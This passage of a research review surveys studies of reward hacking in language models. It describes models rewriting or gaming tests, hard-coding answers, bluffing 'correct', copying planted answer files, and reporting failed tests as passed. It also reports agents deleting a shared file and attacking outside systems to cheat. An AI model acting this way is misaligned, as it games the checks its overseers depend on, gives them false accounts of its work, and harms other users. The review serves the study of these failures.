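Researchers can also keep the exploit fixed and change the intended task. Prime Intellect asked its model for a short text on a topic such as the benefits of exercise and checked the text against up to nine requirements, including exactly five sentences, no commas and only lowercase letters. The total reward was a weighted average of the score on these checks and a hidden reward for using the word "silver".

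| How the task was scored | Task reward during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All checks had to pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counted | At the maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one check had to pass | At the maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

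The word spread fastest when the task was practically impossible, and faster than average when the task was trivial. Prime Intellect explains that in both cases, all the attempts earn about the same task reward, so the hidden word accounts for nearly all the difference in total reward between them. When the model can still improve at the task, part of the training signal goes to the task.

The difference between 38 and 77 steps is large, but the smaller differences could be due to chance, given how much the onset varied in Deng and colleagues' repeated runs. The two versions in which the task reward could improve differ by 19 steps, and the slower of the two trivial versions is only seven steps ahead of one of those.

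Adding "silver" also breaks none of the nine rules, so the model could add it and still do the task. This differs from most of the exploits discussed so far, such as GenProg's empty list, which replaced a working program. The experiment shows how two rewards share the training signal, but not whether a model abandons a task because it is hard.

In one variation, Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", so using "silver" ruled out a perfect score. The word became even more common, apparently because the rule also excluded many other words, which made it harder to improve at the task. Adding requirements to block an exploit could therefore encourage it.

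Lyu and colleagues found that training on easy problems protected against exploits. They compared easy problems, which the starting model had solved five to seven times in eight tries, with hard ones, which it had solved once or twice. In 7 of 12 pairs of otherwise identical runs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Their exploits, such as answering "{", replaced an honest answer, and most honest answers to easy problems already earned reward, so an exploit there scored little better than average. The training update for a rewarded exploit was about 2.6 times as strong on hard problems as on easy ones.

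Hard tasks favored exploits in both studies, but easy tasks did so only when the model could add the exploit to an honest answer. This may also explain why Deng and colleagues saw cheating start earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. They suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. When they used SimHack to choose four other orderings, cheating took 97% longer on average to reach half of attempts than with four ordinary orderings of the same problems.

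These results complicate the premise that the behaviour an optimizer finds first is the one that becomes established. Changing the honest task barely affects how many choices the exploit needs, but it changes how fast the exploit spreads.

### Easy exploits that training missed

If low coordination were enough, a simple planted exploit should appear in almost every run. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model could edit both its solution file and a separate file containing the test, so it could earn full reward by rewriting the test to always return True.

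The exploit takes about one line of code, but only two of the eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, while the other six got better at the puzzle. One of the two cheaters, Qwen2.5-3B, changed the target to match an expression it could already compute and never rewrote the test. Changing the target takes more coordination than rewriting the test, because the expression and the new target have to agree.

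The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that cheated. The fine-tuned models still cheated close to 0% of the time at first, but most began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 96% of its answers, nearly always by rewriting the test. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the same model hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

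They also varied the proportion of cheating examples in a set fixed at 2,000. In all three small models they tested, cheating began later with 5% cheating examples than with 10% or 20%. In one model, Llama 3.2 3B, all three mixtures eventually led to cheating in about 80% of attempts, so the proportion affected only the timing. In the other two, the 5% mixture also led to less cheating at the end.

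Rewriting the test took the same few choices with or without these examples, so coordination can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning presumably raised the exploit's baseline frequency from almost zero to a low level that reinforcement learning could amplify. But one of the larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, never learned to cheat.

In a 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic's researchers likewise taught their model about exploits through synthetic documents or described them in the prompt, then trained it in real coding environments. The study therefore can't show how soon the model would have found those exploits by itself.

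EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments in which researchers planted 26 types of exploit in about 750 coding problems and hid clues to them in the problem descriptions. The easiest exploit required only a particular piece of text in a comment. The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits in one run were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

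Further experiments suggest that the models missed exploits more because they didn't look for them than because they couldn't find them. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used about 25%, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

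Yet smaller Qwen3 models readily learned to cheat in Deng and colleagues' experiments. One difference is that a single exploit, writing run_tests(), worked on all of their problems. When 26 types of exploit are spread over 750 problems, each type earns reward on only a small share of them, so a model that finds one gets little practice with it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

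### Special-casing spreads, ordinary bugs do not

Deng and colleagues also studied special-casing. The prompt included a few example tests and asked for the simplest code that passed them. A program got full reward if it passed either these examples or a much larger set of hidden tests. One rewarded program returned the right answers for the three examples, including 580,986 for a five-by-five grid, and zero for every other input.

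Before training, most wrong programs that passed the examples were honest attempts with a mistake. Clear special-casing was much rarer, but it came to dominate. This counts against predictions based on baseline frequency alone, since both kinds of program earned the same reward.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined ordinary bugs rather than planted exploits, using the weak tests that came with a public set of programming tasks, about three per task. Comparison runs used around 100 extra tests per task instead. In five runs of 400 steps each, a small model trained on the weak tests regularly earned reward for programs that failed the extra tests, and close to half of these were genuinely wrong. But their share reached its long-run level in the first few steps and did not grow, even when training continued for twice as long. In two other models, the share stayed flat or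 declined.

These wrong programs were easy to reach and fully rewarded from the start, so their failure to spread contradicts the premise that behaviour rewarded early becomes established. They probably failed to spread partly because they earned no more than correct programs. They also had little in common, and in the largest group Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. Reinforcing a mistake in a sorting program, for example, does little to make the model repeat it when calculating a date.

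The model can reuse special-casing on any problem with visible examples. Each success on one problem can make special-casing more likely on the others, as with the policy that copies answers from the prompt. SimHack supports this explanation. When Deng and colleagues looked for problems where cheating most increased cheating elsewhere, the top three all involved hard-coding or similar shortcuts. If this explanation is right, researchers should measure the strategy's baseline frequency across all problems and consider how well it transfers between them.

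Khalifa and colleagues found an even broader kind of transfer. They trained models on the number puzzle, then gave the models ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests. They used another language model to identify programs that copied answers from these tests. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that copied answers rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models had mostly cheated on the puzzle by changing files, so they must have learned something more general than that one trick.

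### When the first behaviour gives way

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) follows, step by step, a training run in which honest behaviour came first. The run trained a 14-billion-parameter model on competition programming problems with faulty tests, which the model could exploit by, for example, returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The share of problems the model really solved peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%. Exploits reached a quarter of attempts, and stayed there, only from about step 164.

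The model found honest solutions long before it found the exploits, but the exploits earned more reward. By the end of training, it passed 86% of the faulty tests, far more than it had ever passed honestly. As with the StarCraft team and the shields, the difference in reward explains this outcome better than the order of discovery does.

Beigi and colleagues then took a copy of the model from around step 180 and rewarded it only for real solutions. After 80 steps, exploits had fallen to 3% of attempts, which was still far more common than in the original model. When they brought back the faulty tests, exploits returned to a quarter of attempts in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

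One exploit can also displace another. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second exploit became established after the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. Once most attempts used the first exploit, another could spread only if it earned reward more reliably.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a rule for when an honest skill can win against an exploit that needs almost no skill. In one of its tasks, a model has to say whether a program is correct. The model always gets a reward for answering "correct", even when the program has a bug, so it can exploit the task with a one-word false answer. To get a reward for answering "buggy", it must also supply an input on which the program fails.

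Suppose the bluff gets reward b, a valid input gets reward r, and the model finds a valid input with probability p. Honesty then gets more reward on average if p × r is greater than b. One of the models succeeded 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a valid input had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. Across programming, logic puzzles and school mathematics, honesty never collapsed in a run above this threshold, even though the bluff was always the easier behaviour.

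Runs just above the threshold often moved towards bluffing at first and later returned to honest answers. Some of the programs were correct, and rewarding the answer "correct" for these also made the bluff more likely. This effect faded once the model had settled on its answers for those programs.

Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model's skill improved quickly enough. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles with p × r at 95% of b. In four runs, honest answers earned reward only when a checker accepted them. In four others, honest answers earned reward at random, at the same average rate as the starting model's valid answers, so solving the puzzles better did not increase the reward. All four runs with random rewards collapsed into bluffing. The four with the checker also moved towards bluffing at first, but recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers.

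The order of training also mattered. On harder puzzles, where the average reward for an honest answer (p × r) was 92% of the reward for a bluff (b), a model trained with these rewards from the start answered honestly at most 47% of the time after 160 steps. Three other runs first trained the model with no reward for bluffing and then switched to the same rewards, and in all three it continued to answer honestly at least 67% of the time. The earlier training had also raised the model's success rate from 66% to 77%, so when bluffing was first rewarded, an honest answer earned about 7% more than a bluff on average. Honesty may therefore have persisted because it was established first, because it earned more, or both.

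## Whether harder tasks push language models towards exploits

An evolving population can find an exploit only by chance, but a trained language model can also read its instructions, notice two ways to finish the task, judge what each would require, and choose one on its first attempt. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) writes that early algorithms found high-scoring loopholes "more or less by accident", whereas many cases from 2026 look deliberate.

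There is some evidence that language models choose exploits knowingly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that models which cheated on its tasks showed they knew users did not want them to cheat, and disavowed cheating when asked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits by models that display their reasoning. In Thaman's examples, the models treat the exploit as an efficient way to do the job, so they chose it but may not have thought of it as cheating. An exploit without written reasoning is not necessarily an accident, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing.

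When a model can choose between honest work and an exploit, its choice depends on how hard the honest work is as well as how easy the exploit is. Suppose finishing a task earns a model 100 points and each step subtracts one. Honest work takes 12 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, so it earns 78 points on average. An exploit that takes two steps and always works earns 98. The model cheats only if its reluctance to cheat, measured in points, is less than the 20-point difference. Now suppose honest work on a harder version takes 23 steps and succeeds 60% of the time, while the exploit stays the same. Honest work then earns 37 points on average, and the difference grows to 61. A model with a reluctance of 30 points would do the first task honestly and cheat on the second.

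Real models probably don't calculate like this, but the example separates the effort a route takes, its chance of success, and the model's reluctance to take it, which blind search doesn't have. Most of the studies below test finished models, so no training amplifies what the models do during the tests. The exploit rates they report are the rates from which further training would start.

### More honest work, the same exploit

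Thaman gave 13 models tasks such as searching logs, building data pipelines and speeding up programs. In one task, the models had to list identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. Solving it as intended takes about eight tool calls, which are commands the model runs on the computer. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied it in two calls. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task as intended.

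Each task also had a hard version with the same loopholes but up to ten times as much data, more decoys, and tighter limits on time and memory. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one, and all 13 models cheated more on the hard one. The last column of the table shows the cheating rate expected if a model's chance of cheating per tool call were the same in both versions.

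| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard | Hard rate if the chance per call stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
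| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For the seven models that cheat most, longer tasks could have raised the rate just by giving them more opportunities, without making them more inclined to cheat. The rates of the six that cheat least rose well above the prediction, which fits Thaman's view that their training suppresses exploits only while honest work is manageable. But the data for these six are the weakest. Thaman notes that only the pattern across all 13 models is statistically significant, not the increase from near zero in any single model.

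Thaman also joined up to seven tasks into chains in which each task needed the results of the one before. Cheating rose sharply when chains reached five tasks, then levelled off. The fifth task is the first whose result the model can't check, because the grader uses hidden data. If only the amount of work mattered, cheating should have risen more evenly, so uncertainty about success probably matters too.

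Cheating rates depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning. On the same standard tasks, V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. That gap of 13.3 percentage points is larger than the rise from standard to hard tasks for any model in the table.

### Games with a planted answer

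Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models text games and access to a simulated file system. The files included the game's solution and its source code, which contained an exploitable bug. The researchers set five difficulty levels for each of three games, reducing the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, increasing the disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and increasing the random moves that shuffle the 15-puzzle from 5 to 50.

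Five models played ten games at each difficulty level. For most models and games, the share of games with an exploit rose steadily with difficulty. Roth and colleagues report the rates for each level only as a graph, and a single game changes a model's rate by ten percentage points. They give figures for 12 models on a wider set of games at fixed difficulty. The share of runs in which the model read a planted solution ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 56.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast. For planted bugs, the share ranged from 8% to 50%.

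The Tower of Hanoi shows how difficulty can make an exploit more worthwhile. Solving it honestly takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. The planted bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which reduces the minimums to 5 and 13. The exploit saves 2 moves at the easiest level and 114 at the hardest.

Language models cheat more at Wordle with two guesses than with six, probably because they predict that they would lose by playing honestly. Having fewer guesses makes the game much harder to win, but it also reduces the effort of playing honestly and the number of turns in which to cheat, so neither extra effort nor extra opportunity can explain the increase.

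Roth and colleagues also kept Wordle's difficulty fixed and varied how hard it was to reach a planted file containing the solution. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted in a crowded directory tree, with the key stored elsewhere. Exploits became steadily rarer as the file became harder to reach. Two of the models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every run at the easiest level and never at the other five. This is good evidence that models exploit more when the exploit is easier, although a model could also take a prompt that gives the file's location as permission to open it.

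Even a model that can choose whether to cheat may first have to find the exploit. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often played several games before their first exploit, then almost always cheated again. This resembles discovery followed by amplification, but it happened within a single conversation and without any training.

### Signs of failure before cheating

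In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models for a sign that a task was going badly. They had the models write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. For each model, they subtracted its average internal activity for the good stories from its average for the bad ones, and called the resulting pattern *task badness*. They could then measure how strongly the pattern appeared at any point in the model's work.

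Researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models they studied, coding problems whose tests contradicted each other and told it not to change the tests. In 48 runs, it changed them anyway. Over the ten turns before it did so, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall strength of the model's internal activity. It hardly rose in 48 honest runs. No particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which the model cheated in the others. Task badness fell to 0.8% after the model cheated, but ended at 5.6% in the honest runs.

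The researchers then changed the pattern directly. Weakening it reduced cheating on one problem from 97% to 39% of runs, and strengthening it on another raised cheating from 41% to 87%. With the pattern weakened, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. These changes affected how often the model cheated without making it any easier or harder to cheat or to solve the problem honestly.

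Failure seems to matter more than difficulty here. Weakening a second pattern, made from stories about hard tasks that were still progressing, reduced cheating only to 77%. Suppressing task badness even more strongly stopped the cheating, but the model then often reported that failed tests had passed.

These changes were about ten times as large as the natural rise before cheating, so task badness probably explains only part of ordinary cheating. The results differed between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was just as high in runs where the model failed honestly as in runs where it cheated. Gemma-4-31B showed the rise on the contradictory tests but not in a business exercise where it could copy a competitor's work, perhaps because it didn't treat copying as forbidden.

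### Closed routes and laborious exploits

A problem with contradictory tests has no honest solution, so cheating on it can't show that the exploit was easier than honest work. In the points example, an exploit that takes 60 steps and works 80% of the time is worth 20 points, while giving up is worth nothing. A model with a reluctance of only ten points would therefore attempt the exploit. The same model would ignore it on the ordinary task, where honest work is worth 78 points.

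Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B on a hard programming problem that could be solved honestly. The model could cheat by calling a forbidden function that returned the answer. It cheated in 5 runs, failed honestly in 19 and solved the problem in 15. Task badness again rose before cheating, so the pattern isn't limited to impossible tasks, though only five runs involved cheating.

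Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine models on 20 software problems after removing every copy of the answer from the computer. Eight of the models searched for one anyway. They usually tried to solve the problem honestly first and began searching when they got stuck, starting in obvious places and moving to more obscure ones. These exploits weren't easy, since they couldn't work, but the models apparently expected them to. Gui attributes the searching to a habit learned in training environments that did leak answers, but didn't run a training experiment to test this.

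The models differed greatly in how often they searched for the answer. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so on nine of the ten problems from the FFmpeg and LLVM software projects, and Kimi K2.7 on one. The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, made a suspicious search on only one of the full set of 20 problems, the same build failure that Kimi searched for. Gui considers such a search ordinary engineering for a build failure.

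Gui concludes that difficulty triggers the attempts. Gui measured difficulty by how much a model's score varied between tries, and the two problems on which no model searched were among the easiest by this measure. The measure is imperfect because a model's score also doesn't vary on a problem it always fails. Gui also chose the problems to be hard, so there are few easy ones for comparison.

Some exploits take more work than an ordinary solution. Rogero describes a test that required Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions by searching the web. In some runs, it instead worked out which published test it was taking and tried to recover the answer key, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked several outside organisations' systems, apparently to cheat on tests. Rogero also reports that models often try more elaborate methods when someone blocks a simpler one.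 Ease may therefore influence which exploit a model tries first, even when it doesn't explain why the model cheats.

### The wording of the task

Changing only the instructions can make the same exploit more or less common. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra play chess against a strong program. The prompt said that the game would measure "your ability", and Astra could run a chess program of its own. Astra used one in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. After reading it, Astra played five games without the program and lost them all.

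A shorter change, replacing "ability" with "own reasoning", reduced the use of the program to one game in ten. The program was as easy to run as before and an honest win was no more likely, so neither factor can explain the drop. Hoang suggests that Astra had taken "ability" to include its tools. A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that finding the right wording afterwards does little to help people who need to know beforehand that a model will do what they intend.

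Clearer instructions don't always reduce cheating. In METR's results from 2025, as reproduced by Rogero, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt also asked it not to cheat. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. In Roth and colleagues' games, forbidding exploits made them rarer in all five models but didn't eliminate them. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect, and Claude and Gemini cheated less when told this.

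### Models that rarely cheat

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The reports drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. For each of 20 models, it measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent was asked to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

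InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%, and Grok 4.7 had 50.9%.

All the models faced the same scenarios, so they all had the same shortcuts available. Ease may still explain part of the difference in cheating, because honest work may be easier for the strongest models, giving them less reason to cheat. But Thaman's older results are evidence against ease as the main explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, yet on the standard versions Opus never cheated and o3 cheated 11.8% of the time.

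Reluctance is a more likely reason for such gaps. *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, finds that rates of bad behaviour are correlated across tasks. This may reflect a general propensity in each model or a common cause such as the developer's priorities, neither of which depends on how easy a particular exploit is.

A low rate of cheating in tests may not carry over to real work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated close to 0% of the time in almost every environment of an unfinished benchmark. In one environment where it did cheat, telling it in one sentence that the environment measured agents' behaviour reduced the rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak grader in a separate programming task. The author did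 this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Further training with a faulty reward could amplify even a 0.8% rate of exploits, as it amplified cheating from a few examples in Khalifa and colleagues' models.
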